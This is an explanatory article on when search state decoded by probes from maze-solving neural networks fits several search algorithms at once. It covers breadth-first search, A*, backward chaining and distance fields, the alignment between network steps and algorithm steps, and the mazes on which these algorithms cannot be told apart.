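# When search state decoded from a neural network fits several search algorithms

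## Background: search algorithms and the reading of their state from a network

A search algorithm is a procedure for finding a route through a graph, a set of points with links between them. As it runs, it keeps a record of which points it has processed and which it will process next. Neural networks can also learn to find routes from examples, but their procedure is encoded in the trained weights and nobody writes it down. To study what a network does, researchers often train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from the network's activations (the numbers it computes while producing its answer). If a probe can recover which cells of a maze the network has already processed, researchers can compare that record with the one a known algorithm would keep on the same maze.

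The states decoded from a network can match more than one search algorithm. In an invented example, a network takes five steps to solve an open three-by-three grid with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. A probe marks one cell as visited after the first step, then three, six, eight and finally all nine, in a diagonal front that moves from start to goal. One researcher might conclude that the network runs breadth-first search, which visits cells in order of their distance from the start. Another might conclude that it runs A*, which orders cells by the sum of that distance and an estimate of the distance still to go. On this grid the sum is four for every cell, so A* visits the cells in the same diagonal order if it breaks ties in favour of cells nearer the start. The probe's output therefore can't show which of the two algorithms the network runs.

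### Graphs, mazes and search state

A graph consists of points, called nodes, and links between them, called edges. An edge may run one way only, and it may have a weight. A maze is a graph in which each open cell is a node and an edge joins two adjacent cells if no wall stands between them. Every edge in a maze runs both ways and has a weight of one step. A perfect maze has no loops, so exactly one path joins any two cells. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier work trained and tested two well-known maze-solving networks only on loop-free mazes.

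The vocabulary of search state goes back at least to *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968), which introduced A*. The paper assumes that an algorithm is given a start node and an operator that produces the neighbours of any node, rather than the whole graph. Expanding a node means applying the operator to it. The frontier is the set of nodes that the algorithm has generated but not yet expanded, and the visited set is the set of nodes it has expanded. The paper calls these nodes open and closed, respectively. The algorithm checks whether a node is the goal when it selects that node for expansion, not when it first generates it, so the goal enters the visited set when the search stops. A layer here is the set of all nodes at a given number of steps from the start, not a layer of a neural network.

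The frontier and the visited set together make up the search state. A graph of N nodes has 2^N possible visited sets. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) derives from this count that a model which carries out exact depth-first search (following one branch as far as it goes, then backing up) needs hidden vectors whose width grows almost in proportion to N. The visited set is convenient to decode because it consists of N yes-or-no facts, one per node.

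### The reference algorithms

A reference algorithm is a known algorithm whose state, computed on the same instance, serves as the standard of comparison. Breadth-first search, in the description that Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, give for a study of human planning, explores states in order of increasing distance from the start. A queue is enough to produce that order:

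```
frontier = queue holding start; visited = empty
while frontier is not empty:
    n = oldest node in frontier; move n to visited
    if n is the goal: stop
    for each neighbour m of n in neither set:
        parent[m] = n; add m to frontier
```

The parent pointers give the path once the search has stopped.

A* replaces the queue with a ranking of nodes by f(n) = g(n) + h(n). Here g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to node n, and h(n), the heuristic, estimates the remaining cost from n to the goal.

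```
g[start] = 0; frontier = {start}; visited = empty
while frontier is not empty:
    n = node in frontier with smallest g[n] + h(n); move n to visited
    if n is the goal: stop
    for each neighbour m of n:
        if m is new, or g[n] + cost(n, m) < g[m]:
            g[m] = g[n] + cost(n, m); parent[m] = n
            put m in frontier (taking it out of visited if it was there)
```

A heuristic h is admissible if it never overestimates the true remaining cost. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael prove that A* returns a cheapest path when h meets this condition, though they apply the word "admissible" to the algorithm rather than the heuristic. They suppose that A* is about to stop at the goal with a path that costs more than an optimal one. Some node on an optimal path must still be in the frontier, and its f is at most the optimal cost because h does not overestimate. That is less than the f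 of the goal, so A* would have selected that node instead.

Consistency is a stronger condition than admissibility. It requires that h(n) ≤ cost(n, m) + h(m) for every edge from n to m, and that h is zero at the goal. The value of f then never falls along a path, and A* has found the cheapest route to a node by the time it selects that node, so the last line of the pseudocode never removes a node from the visited set. On a grid, the usual heuristic is the Manhattan distance, which is the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the goal, ignoring walls. It is admissible and consistent. If h is zero everywhere and every edge costs one step, A* expands nodes layer by layer like breadth-first search, though the order within a layer may differ.

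Greedy best-first search ignores g and ranks nodes only by their estimated distance to the goal. It often reaches the goal after few expansions, but the path it returns may be longer than necessary.

```
as breadth-first search, except:
    n = node in frontier with smallest h(n); move n to visited
```

Backward chaining starts from the other end.

```
frontier = queue holding goal; visited = empty
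while frontier is not empty:
    n = oldest node in frontier; move n to visited
    if n is the start: stop
    for each node m with an edge from m to n, in neither set:
        next[m] = n; add m to frontier
```

In a maze, where every edge runs both ways, backward chaining is breadth-first search with the start and goal exchanged. In a directed tree whose edges point away from the root, each node has at most one incoming edge, so backward chaining follows a single path from the goal up toward the root.

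Two other procedures appear often in the maze literature. Bidirectional search runs from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. Dead-end filling repeatedly closes any cell that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. In a perfect maze, this leaves only the path between them.

### Two searches on one small graph

This example uses a perfect maze with six nodes, S, A, B, C, D and G, where S is the start and G is the goal. The edges are S–A, A–B, A–C, C–D and C–G. B and D are dead ends, and the path from S to G is S, A, C, G. Both searches below break ties by adding neighbours to the queue in alphabetical order.

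| Step | Breadth-first search expands | Frontier | Visited set | Backward chaining expands | Frontier | Visited set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | S | – | – | G | – |
| 1 | S | A | S | G | C | G |
| 2 | A | B, C | S, A | C | A, D | G, C |
| 3 | B | C | S, A, B | A | D, B, S | G, C, A |
| 4 | C | D, G | S, A, B, C | D | B, S | G, C, A, D |
| 5 | D | G | S, A, B, C, D | B | S | G, C, A, D, B |
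| 6 | G | – | all six | S | – | all six |

The final visited sets are identical, so someone who decoded only the last state could not tell which search had run. After step 3, however, the two sets share only node A. The visited sets also depend on when the search checks for the goal. If breadth-first search checked whether each node was the goal when generating it, it would stop at step 4, and D would never enter the visited set.

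### Distance fields

A distance field stores each node's true path distance from the start or from the goal. Here, the distances from the goal are G 0, C 1, A 2, D 2, B 3 and S 3. With these values, the path can be found without further search by moving from S to the neighbour with the lower value and repeating until the value reaches zero. The field is a stored quantity, not a procedure, and it could come from a breadth-first search from the goal, a table prepared in advance, or a rule that repeatedly adjusts each node's value until it is consistent with its neighbours' values.

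*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) describes a maze-solving network in which a front spreads from the goal and reaches each cell once, at a time set by the cell's distance from the goal. The paper identifies this front as breadth-first search. The front leaves behind values that increase with distance from the goal, and a path from the start then follows decreasing values to the goal.

*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) describes a solver that gets 99.9% of its 30-by-30-cell test mazes right. One of its hidden layers settles to a distance-like field through repeated updates. If the layer starts from zero, a cell at distance d from the goal first takes a nonzero value after d + 1 updates, so a snapshot taken midway looks like a search in progress. But the updates converge to the same field from any starting values, so the settled field doesn't show the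 order in which its values arose. A further stage then starts with every open cell switched on and switches cells off from the tips of the branches inwards until only the path is left. A researcher who decoded that stage alone would probably report dead-end filling.

### Networks that learn to search

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, take the maze as text. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to read a description of a maze and continue it with the shortest path. The description listed the connected pairs of cells in random order, followed by the start and the target. Their larger model, with about 9.6 million parameters, produced the exact path in 82.4% of unseen loop-free six-by-six mazes.

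Other transformers learn to write out the search before the answer. In *Beyond A∗*, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) logged runs of A* as text, with one entry when a node joins the frontier and another when it moves to the visited set, and trained a model to produce such logs. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) uses written traces from several search strategies, including breadth-first search; its printed breadth-first example lists 33 cells for a path of 14. Readers can check the order of expansion in the text these models write, but the text doesn't establish whether the activations also hold the frontier and visited sets. A model trained on one algorithm's logs may also end up searching differently. After Lehnert and colleagues trained their model further on its own shorter logs, it solved puzzles with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than A*, and they concluded that it no longer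 imitated A*.

Recurrent grid networks receive the maze as an image and repeatedly apply the same block of computation, updating every cell at once. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained such networks on 9 by 9 pixel mazes and found that they could solve many 13 by 13 mazes if allowed more iterations. At every iteration, the network outputs its confidence that each pixel lies on the path. In one example, the fourth output shows two routes leading away from the start, and by the seventh only the correct one is left. The network might be running a forward search that has tried two branches, or it might equally have filled most of the dead ends and have one long branch still to remove.

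*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a closely related agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent performs three internal rounds of computation, called ticks, before each move.

A latent reasoning model is a language model that feeds a hidden vector back in as its next input, instead of writing out each intermediate reasoning step and reading it back as text. This leaves no readable log of the search, so researchers have to infer the algorithm from what they can decode from the vectors or from how the model behaves when they change something.

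### Reading the state with a probe

To decode a visited set, a researcher runs the network on many mazes and records an activation vector x(v, t) for every node v and network step t. The researcher also runs the reference algorithm on the same mazes and labels each pair (v, t) 1 if v is in the visited set at the corresponding moment and 0 otherwise. The usual probe is linear and computes p(v, t) = σ(w · x(v, t) + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make p match the labels as closely as possible. On a new maze, the probe gives each node a probability at each network step, and the nodes with probabilities above 0.5 form the decoded visited set for that step.

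The source of x depends on the architecture. In a grid network, each cell has its own place in the activations, so Bush and colleagues could apply one small probe, with 160 parameters, at every square of the board. A transformer's activations have no separate place for each cell, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues read the entire maze from a single vector at the token that opens the path. They used a separate probe for every cell, direction and network layer, so a six-by-six maze takes 144 probes per network layer.

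Ivanitskiy and colleagues decoded walls, which are part of the input, and Bush and colleagues decoded plans, so neither decoded search state in the strict sense. The plans specify, for each square, whether the agent will step onto it or push a box off it later in the episode, and in which direction. Bush and colleagues took these labels from what the agent went on to do. The decoded plans grew from tick to tick, forward from boxes and backward from targets, with several pieces growing at once, and from this they inferred something resembling "parallelized bidirectional search". Because a probe can sometimes work out the label by itself, they also trained probes on the raw board alone, and these did clearly worse. The plans are well supported, but the name of the algorithm rests on the researchers' interpretation of how examples unfold, because a plan that lengthens at both ends does not show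 which squares the agent considered and rejected.

Some researchers infer a network's algorithm without a probe. *NeuralSolver* (2024) includes pictures of how a recurrent network's internal state changes between iterations, and concludes from them that the network "appears to" run a parallel algorithm that starts at the dead ends.

### Alignment

To label data for a visited-set probe, the researcher has to choose an alignment, a mapping from steps or layers of the network to steps of the reference algorithm. A* expands one node at a time, while a recurrent grid network updates all cells in every iteration and may mark a whole layer of cells at once, so that no iteration matches the state of A* halfway through that layer. The alignment can be written as a non-decreasing function a. If V(k) is the visited set of the algorithm after k expansions, the set decoded at network step t is compared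 with V(a(t)).

For a network that advances one layer per step on the six-node maze, the natural alignment with breadth-first search is 1, 2, 4, 6. These are the running totals of nodes in the layers, which hold one, one, two and two nodes. On the open grid from the beginning, the alignment is 1, 3, 6, 8, 9 for both breadth-first search and A*. The comparison excludes anything either algorithm does between these points.

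Matching each layer to one step of the algorithm is an assumption. In the networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues, an iteration consists of four convolutions, each of which (in the standard version) lets a pixel draw on its immediate neighbours. Information can therefore travel up to four pixels in one iteration, and the distance may vary between iterations. Because researchers choose the alignment between layers and steps before they train the probe, a researcher who tries several alignments and keeps the best has fitted part of the result.

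Comparing only final answers avoids the need for alignment. Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling on about 143,000 mazes and found that one recurrent network gave the same output in 98.8% of them, including the same wrong output on mazes with loops, where dead-end filling fails. They say that the network "emulates" the algorithm, and they count the agreement as stronger only when the intermediate states also match. Their caution was justified, because when they allowed the start to have more than one open neighbour, which dead-end filling can handle, the network's accuracy on mazes of 9 by 9 pixels fell from 100% to 72%.

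## What identification requires, and which agreements no maze can remove

Matching outputs did not rule out algorithms other than dead-end filling, so Knutson and colleagues wrote that their network "emulates" it. A match can identify the algorithm a network runs only if the researcher first fixes a list of candidate algorithms, a set of instances, the permitted alignments and a tolerance for decoding error.

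Let D(M, t) be the visited set that a probe decodes on maze M at network step t, and let V(A, M, k) be the visited set of candidate algorithm A on M after k expansions. An alignment is a rule that gives each maze a non-decreasing function a from network steps to expansions. Under a given alignment, the error of A on M is the largest share of nodes, over all steps t, that belong to exactly one of D(M, t) and V(A, M, a(t)). Candidate A fits if a single permitted alignment keeps its error within the tolerance ε on every maze. The data identify A if A fits and no other candidate does.

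If two candidates both lie within ε of the decoded sets, they lie within 2ε of each other. A maze is therefore certain to rule out one of them only if their visited sets differ at some step on more than 2ε of the nodes under every permitted choice of alignments. With a tolerance of 5% and a graph of 900 nodes, the sets must differ on more than 90 nodes.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general framework with similar parts: a set of questions about the network, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure of how badly an explanation answers the questions. It calls the problem "non-identifiability" when several incompatible explanations fit equally well, and "misspecification" when even the best one fits poorly. Identifying an algorithm in this sense rules out only the other candidates on the list, not algorithms that nobody included.

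### How identification fails

The probe marked a diagonal front on the open three-by-three grid. If the list of candidates holds only breadth-first search and backward chaining, these data identify breadth-first search, because backward chaining visits the goal corner first. If the researcher adds A* with ties broken in favour of cells nearer the start, two candidates fit, and the same recordings from the same network no longer identify the algorithm.

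When breadth-first search and A* with the Manhattan distance both fit the decoded search state on a set of mazes, adding another maze can distinguish them. Take a corridor of five cells with the start in the middle and the goal at the right-hand end. Breadth-first search visits cells on both sides of the start. A* never visits the left side, because the first cell there has f = 1 + 3 = 4, while every cell on the way to the goal has f = 2. If the probe marks cells on the left as visited, A* no longer fits.

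Identification depends just as much on which alignments are permitted. In a corridor of n cells with the start and goal at opposite ends, the cells that forward search has not visited after k expansions are exactly the cells that backward chaining has visited after n − k. A linear probe can mark unvisited cells as easily as visited ones, by reversing the signs of w and b, so only the rule that alignments never run backwards distinguishes the two searches there. If no candidate fits, a researcher can widen the set of permitted alignments until one does. That candidate then meets the definition, but the identification may mean little, because widening the set differently might have favoured another candidate.

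In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues pass each layer's activations through a one-to-one function and let separate groups of the resulting coordinates stand for an algorithm's variables. They test the match with interchange interventions, overwriting one group with its value from a run on another input and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They prove that if the function may take any form, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, under assumptions they consider reasonable. The most important assumption here is that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so that the activations still contain the whole input.

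The theorem establishes only that a suitable function exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In their experiments, though, a flexible non-linear function brought language models with random, untrained weights into perfect agreement with an algorithm for working out which of two people in a sentence receives an object. On a simpler task, one of three algorithms stayed near 50% agreement whichever function they used, which they attribute to the function's limited capacity. Researchers studying maze networks therefore have to restrict the probe as well as the alignment. If every layer retains the whole maze, a flexible enough probe could compute the visited set of any search by itself.

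Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they disputed whether people answer questions about imagined scenes using picture-like representations or sets of propositions. John Anderson (1978), in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not decide between the two. Suppose one theory represents a scene as r and transforms it with a process T. A rival theory can represent the scene as f(r), where f is a one-to-one translation, and use a process that translates f(r) back to r, applies T and translates the result with f. Both theories predict the same answers to every question. Anderson allowed that physiological data might settle the dispute.

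Zenon Pylyshyn (1979) replied in *Validating Computational Models* that equal outputs are too weak a standard for a computational theory. A model that imitates another by translating back and forth does extra work, and that work should affect how time and difficulty vary from one task to the next. The same argument applies to search, where a network that expands one node per step and a network that expands a layer per step may return the same paths, but the first needs many more steps on a maze with wide layers. Decoded activations also resemble the physiological data that Anderson had in mind, but Sutter and colleagues' result shows that they limit the choice of f only if the researcher limits the probe.

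### Four kinds of agreement

When two candidates both fit, the remedy depends on why they agree.

| Where the agreement holds | Example | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| On every instance | A distance field cut at t, and breadth-first search after layer t | No maze; only evidence other than the visited set at the matching step, or a wider class of graphs |
| Up to tie-breaking | The order of nodes within a layer in breadth-first search and in A* with h = 0 | A tie-breaking rule fixed in advance |
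| On a family of instances | All forward searches in a corridor with the start at one end and the goal at the other | A maze outside the family |
| In the metric or the probe | Breadth-first search and backward chaining on the six-node maze, if only the final visited sets count | A different metric, or a control on the probe |

Two search algorithms can match for more than one reason. For example, A* and breadth-first search agree on the open three-by-three grid both because the grid has no walls and because of how A* breaks ties.

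*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes underdetermination as a structural feature of inference from finite evidence. The term comes from the philosophy of science and refers to cases where incompatible explanations are equally consistent with all the available evidence. When two candidates agree on every instance, more evidence of the same type can't distinguish them. A researcher could decode the visited set without error on every possible maze and still be unable to rule out either candidate. The next three subsections prove such agreements from the definitions of the algorithms.

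### Breadth-first search and the distance field

Suppose every edge has length 1. Let d(v) be the distance from the start to node v, and let layer k be the set of nodes with d(v) = k. Once breadth-first search has expanded layers 0 to t, its visited set is the set of nodes with d(v) ≤ t, and its frontier is layer t + 1.

The proof is by induction. After the search expands the start, the visited set is layer 0 and the frontier consists of the start's neighbours, which are layer 1. Suppose the claim holds for some t. The frontier is a queue, so the search expands all of layer t + 1 before any node it adds in the meantime. Every node it adds is one step from layer t + 1, so its distance is at most t + 2. The distance can't be smaller, because all nodes at distance t + 1 or less are already in the visited set or the frontier. Conversely, the search generates every node at distance t + 2, because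 the node before it on a shortest path lies in layer t + 1. The claim therefore holds for t + 1. The search stops when it expands the goal and may leave the goal's layer unfinished, so the claim covers only the layers before that one.

A distance field contains all of these visited sets. The set after layer t consists of every node whose stored value is at most t. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the graph, so these sets can't distinguish the field from the search in any maze with unit steps.

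The form of the probe still matters. If the field is complete from the start and the activations never change, a single probe with fixed weights marks the same nodes at every step, so it can't reproduce a growing set. The decoded set does grow if the researcher trains a separate probe for each step, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues did for each network layer, because each probe can learn its own threshold. It also grows if the activations include a step counter, because a single probe can then compare d(v) with t.

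A researcher can also test the two descriptions against each other by checking whether the distances of remote nodes can be decoded before a search would reach them. A stored field already contains these distances at the first step, whereas a search in progress has not reached those nodes.

### A* and Dijkstra's algorithm

The same induction proves the earlier remark that A* with h = 0 expands nodes layer by layer. When the frontier is layer t + 1, all its nodes have g = t + 1, and every node generated from them has g = t + 2, so only the order within the layer can vary.

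That freedom can change the final visited set. On the earlier six-node maze, breadth-first search with alphabetical ties expands all six nodes. A* with h = 0 and reverse alphabetical ties expands S, A, C, B and G, then stops without visiting D. A researcher who compared only these two runs might attribute the difference at D to the algorithm, but it comes only from the tie-breaking rule.

Unequal edge costs do separate the two algorithms. A* with h = 0 is then Dijkstra's algorithm, which always expands the node with the lowest-cost known path from the start. Suppose the start has an edge to P at cost 5 and an edge to Q at cost 1, and Q has an edge to R at cost 1. Breadth-first search expands P before R under any tie-breaking rule, because P is one edge away and R is two. Dijkstra's algorithm expands R before P, because the path to R costs 2 and the path to P costs 5. This test works only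 on a network that has learned to use edge costs, which training on ordinary mazes does not encourage.

A* with a consistent heuristic is also Dijkstra's algorithm, but on different costs. Replace the cost c(u, v) of each edge by

c′(u, v) = c(u, v) − h(u) + h(v).

Because h is consistent, none of the new costs is negative. Along a path from the start s to a node n, each intermediate node contributes its h once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel, which leaves

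g′(n) = g(n) − h(s) + h(n) = f(n) − h(s).

The term h(s) is the same for every node, so ranking nodes by g′ gives the same order as ranking them by f. A* replaces the stored path to a node m when it finds a lower-cost one. The new costs shift the total cost of both paths by h(m) − h(s), so the comparison has the same outcome. With the same tie-breaking rule, A* on the old costs and Dijkstra's algorithm on the new costs therefore have identical frontiers and visited sets after every expansion.

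On a grid with the Manhattan distance, a step towards the goal has a new cost of 0 and a step away from it has a new cost of 2. The new distance to a cell is therefore twice the number of steps leading away from the goal on the route with the fewest such steps. Every cell in the open three-by-three grid has a route with no such steps, so every new distance is 0, which is why tie-breaking determined the entire order in that example.

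The visited set after any number of expansions can't show whether a network adds g and h or has built the heuristic into its edge costs. A researcher could look for g and h separately in the activations, but finding h would be weak evidence that the network uses it, because a probe can compute the Manhattan distance from the coordinates of a cell and the goal.

### Backward chaining and the endpoints

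Reversing a graph replaces every edge from m to n with an edge from n to m. Forward breadth-first search on the reversed graph, started from the goal, takes the oldest node n in its queue and adds the nodes that n points to. In the original graph, these are the nodes with an edge to n, the same nodes that backward chaining adds. The two procedures therefore have the same queue and visited set at every expansion and stop at the same point, provided they break ties in the same way.

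Reversing the direction of every move leaves a maze unchanged, so backward chaining in a maze is breadth-first search with the start and goal exchanged. Its visited set after layer t is the set of nodes within t steps of the goal. A distance field measured from the goal therefore reproduces that set, just as one measured from the start reproduces the visited set of forward breadth-first search.

Moving only the start or only the goal distinguishes breadth-first search from backward chaining. If only the goal moves, breadth-first search visits the same nodes until it reaches the old goal or the new one, but backward chaining's visited set changes at the first expansion. On the six-node maze, moving the goal from G to D leaves S, A, B and C as the first four expansions of breadth-first search, but backward chaining begins with D instead of G. If only the start moves, the early states of breadth-first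 search change and those of backward chaining stay the same.

A* ranks nodes using both the start and the goal, so moving either one can change its search order. Dijkstra's algorithm on the original costs doesn't use the goal until it expands that node, so moving the goal can distinguish it from A*. The same test can't distinguish a search from a stored field, because a field measured from the start responds like breadth-first search and a field measured from the goal responds like backward chaining.

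### When two descriptions are both true

Sometimes the rival descriptions are not in conflict. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, extended their maze solver, CRAM, with a hidden layer because the basic version fills dead ends and solved none of their test mazes with loops. In a loop, the choice of side depends on the distance to the goal, and the basic version has nowhere to store it. The hidden layer has one value z for each open cell. Every update replaces all the values at once:

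z(i) ← (sum of z over the open neighbours of i, plus 1 if i is the goal) / m.

The number m is learned and always exceeds 4. If all values start at zero, the front described earlier spreads from the goal. No value is ever negative, so nothing cancels, and after k updates the nonzero cells are those within distance k − 1 of the goal. These are exactly the cells that backward chaining has visited after layer k − 1.

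Expanding the update shows that a cell's settled value is a sum over all walks from the goal to that cell, including walks that double back, where a walk of length ℓ contributes 1/m^(ℓ+1). A cell that many walks reach can therefore have a higher value than another cell at the same distance from the goal. Hoover and colleagues accordingly call the field "distance-like", and a threshold on its settled values may not reproduce the layers.

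If the description concerns which cells are nonzero, a search spreads from the goal, and if it concerns their values, the layer settles into a field. The two descriptions predict different results when a researcher interferes with the run. Hoover and colleagues show that every update cuts the largest error to 4/m of its size or less, so the layer settles to the same field whatever its starting values. If a researcher set every open cell to 1 at the start, no front would appear, yet the layer would reach the same final state. If the researcher erased one value midway, the layer would restore it. Only the description of a settling field predicts either result.

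*The Lagrangian Brain* describes a front that is more like an ordinary search. A silent cell becomes active when a neighbour is active, and then can't become active again for a period. As with CRAM, the front both searches and leaves a field behind. The paper's general theory also has a wave from the present state, ψ = φ + Kψ, and one from the goal, ψ̂ = φ̂ + Kᵀψ̂. K holds the possible transitions and its transpose Kᵀ reverses them, so the second equation is the first on the reversed graph, with the goal as the source. The settled values of CRAM's hidden layer satisfy an equation of the same form, with K equal to the links of the maze divided by m.

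In the paper's maze experiment, the researchers used the training mazes to fit both the choice to start the front at the goal and the order of directions for breaking ties. A front from the start would also lead to a shortest path, so only the selection among equally short paths can make the answers favour one search direction. The fitted search direction therefore probably reflects the method used to generate the answers.

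A wave can also guide a path without a stored field of distances. In *Can the brain use waves to solve planning problems?*, Powell, Winkel and colleagues (2021) simulated a sheet of neurons in which a bump of activity marks the current position and the target keeps sending out waves. Each arriving wave shifts the bump slightly towards the side the wave came from, until the bump reaches the target. They call the method a parallelised variant of breadth-first search, because the wave checks the neighbours of all visited nodes at once. The comparison assumes that every neuron receives enough current to fire. If some did not, the wave could miss nodes that breadth-first search would visit.

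### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

The identities above follow from definitions, so they don't show how often several explanations fit a trained network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation had to state which logic gates the network computes on the way to its answer and which neurons compute them.

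They listed every part of the network that computes XOR correctly on its own, and every consistent way of reading each part's neurons as logic gates. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 readings each. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for placements of each on groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 such placements, with at least one for each algorithm. Passing every interchange intervention is a stricter criterion than those in most probe studies, because it requires the network to respond correctly when the researcher changes its state.

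When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. This gives some support for using varied tasks, since fewer explanations fit a network that has to do more with the same neurons.

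These counts don't transfer directly to maze networks. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, while a researcher can generate as many mazes as needed. The counts also treat the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a network runs A*. The criteria did exclude most algorithms in another XOR network, where Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas and could locate only four in it. But four algorithms still passed, so passing an intervention test doesn't rule out other algorithms.

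Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If it only has to predict and control the network, several explanations may serve equally well, much as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics make the same predictions. But to claim that a network runs breadth-first search *rather than* A* is to claim that only one of the candidate explanations is correct.

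### Equivalence through implementations

If several explanations always fit together, a researcher needs a rule for when to count them as one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. For approximate equivalence, it measures how far apart the two sets of implementations are, using the largest distance from any implementation in either set to the nearest one in the other.

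Nobody can list every implementation, so one method estimates equivalence from samples. It takes two networks and produces variants of each by altering components that don't affect the network's behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or of the other network. The resulting score, called congruity, is 1 if each is closer equally often and 0 if the variant is always closer.

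Sun and Toneva tested the congruity score on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The score therefore separated the algorithms and reflected how closely related they were. But it compares activations only up to a linear transformation, and it indicates whether two networks share an algorithm, not which algorithm they share.

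Equivalence on this definition depends on the chosen level of detail. Sun and Toneva argue that a definition without a fixed level gives pathological results. For search, a researcher therefore has to say which part of the state an interpretation covers. If it covers only the visited set at the end of each layer, breadth-first search and A* with h = 0 are the same interpretation on unit-cost mazes, and the question of which one a network runs has no answer. If it covers the order of expansion, they can differ within a layer. If it also covers unequal edge costs, they are different algorithms, and a weighted graph can show which one the network follows.

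## Mazes and graphs on which different algorithms visit the same nodes

Breadth-first search and A* can differ in which nodes they expand and in what order, but on some mazes they don't. If a study uses only such mazes, adding more of them provides no evidence about which algorithm a network runs. Five kinds of maze or graph have this problem: corridors without forks, directed trees, open grids, winding mazes, and mazes whose goal is the cell farthest from the start.

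### Corridors without forks

A search algorithm makes a choice only when its frontier holds more than one node. In a corridor with the start at one end, the frontier never holds more than one cell, because each expansion adds only the next cell. Breadth-first search, A*, greedy best-first search and depth-first search therefore have the same frontier and visited set after every expansion, whatever heuristic or tie-breaking rule they use. A perfect match with the decoded state would show that the network works forward from the start, but not how it would rank two competing cells.

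Different search algorithms agree completely on a single corridor only if the start is at one end. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained the smaller of their two transformers, with about 1.2 million parameters, only on "forkless" mazes, in which each cell has at most two connections. The start can lie partway along the corridor, in which case the first step is a choice between two arms, the only choice in the maze. On new six-by-six forkless mazes, the model got the first step right 71.5% of the time, compared with 93.0% for a position picked at random from the path. Guessing between two arms would be right half the time.

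Only the cells in the wrong arm can distinguish the forward searches, as in the previous section's five-cell corridor. A* enters that arm only while the f values of the cells there are no higher than the length of the path.

### Directed trees

In a directed tree whose edges point away from the root, there is also only one order in which backward chaining can visit nodes, because it follows a single path up from the goal. The nodes it visits are the goal and its ancestors.

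A* visits the same set if its heuristic is perfect, meaning that h(n) is the true cost from n to the goal. Every node on the path from the root to the goal then has f = g + h equal to the cost of that path. The goal can't be reached from any other node, so h is infinite there. The frontier therefore never holds more than one node with a finite f, and A* follows the path without ties.

In one example, a binary tree has 15 nodes, the start is the root, and the goal is the third of the eight leaves from the left. Backward chaining visits the four nodes on the path between them from the goal up, and A* with a perfect heuristic visits the same four from the root down. Breadth-first search visits ten nodes, because it visits all seven nodes above the leaves and then the first three leaves. The final set of visited nodes therefore distinguishes breadth-first search from the other two algorithms,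 but not those two from each other.

The four visited nodes also form the solution path. A probe that decodes them may therefore have found only the path the network will output, which it could have produced without searching. If the network reads the path from a stored distance field, it has a perfect heuristic, and asking whether it "runs A*" has little meaning.

If every edge runs both ways, backward chaining and A* with a perfect heuristic no longer visit the same nodes. Backward chaining has to visit the leaf that shares the goal's parent, two steps from the goal, before it reaches the root, three steps away. A* never visits that leaf, because the leaf's f is 3 + 2 = 5 and the path from the root to the goal has length 3.

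### Open grids and tie-breaking

Suppose a search starts in the top left corner of an open five-by-five grid and its goal is in the bottom right. A cell g steps from the start has a Manhattan distance of 8 − g to the goal, so f is 8 for all 25 cells and the tie-breaking rule determines the entire order of expansion. The numbers below show that order under two rules. In both cases the search adds neighbours in the order right, down, left, up, and if nodes are still tied, it expands the oldest one in the frontier first.

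```
lowest g first           highest g first
 1  2  4  7 11            1  2  3  4  5
 3  5  8 12 16            .  .  .  .  6
 6  9 13 17 20            .  .  .  .  7
10 14 18 21 23            .  .  .  .  8
15 19 22 24 25            .  .  .  .  9
```

On this open grid, A* visits all 25 cells in the same order as breadth-first search if it breaks ties toward low g, but only nine cells if it breaks ties toward high g. Because g and h always add up to 8, preferring high g means preferring low h, so A* then visits cells in the same order as greedy best-first search. A claim that a network matches A* on open grids therefore has little meaning until the researcher states the tie-breaking rule.

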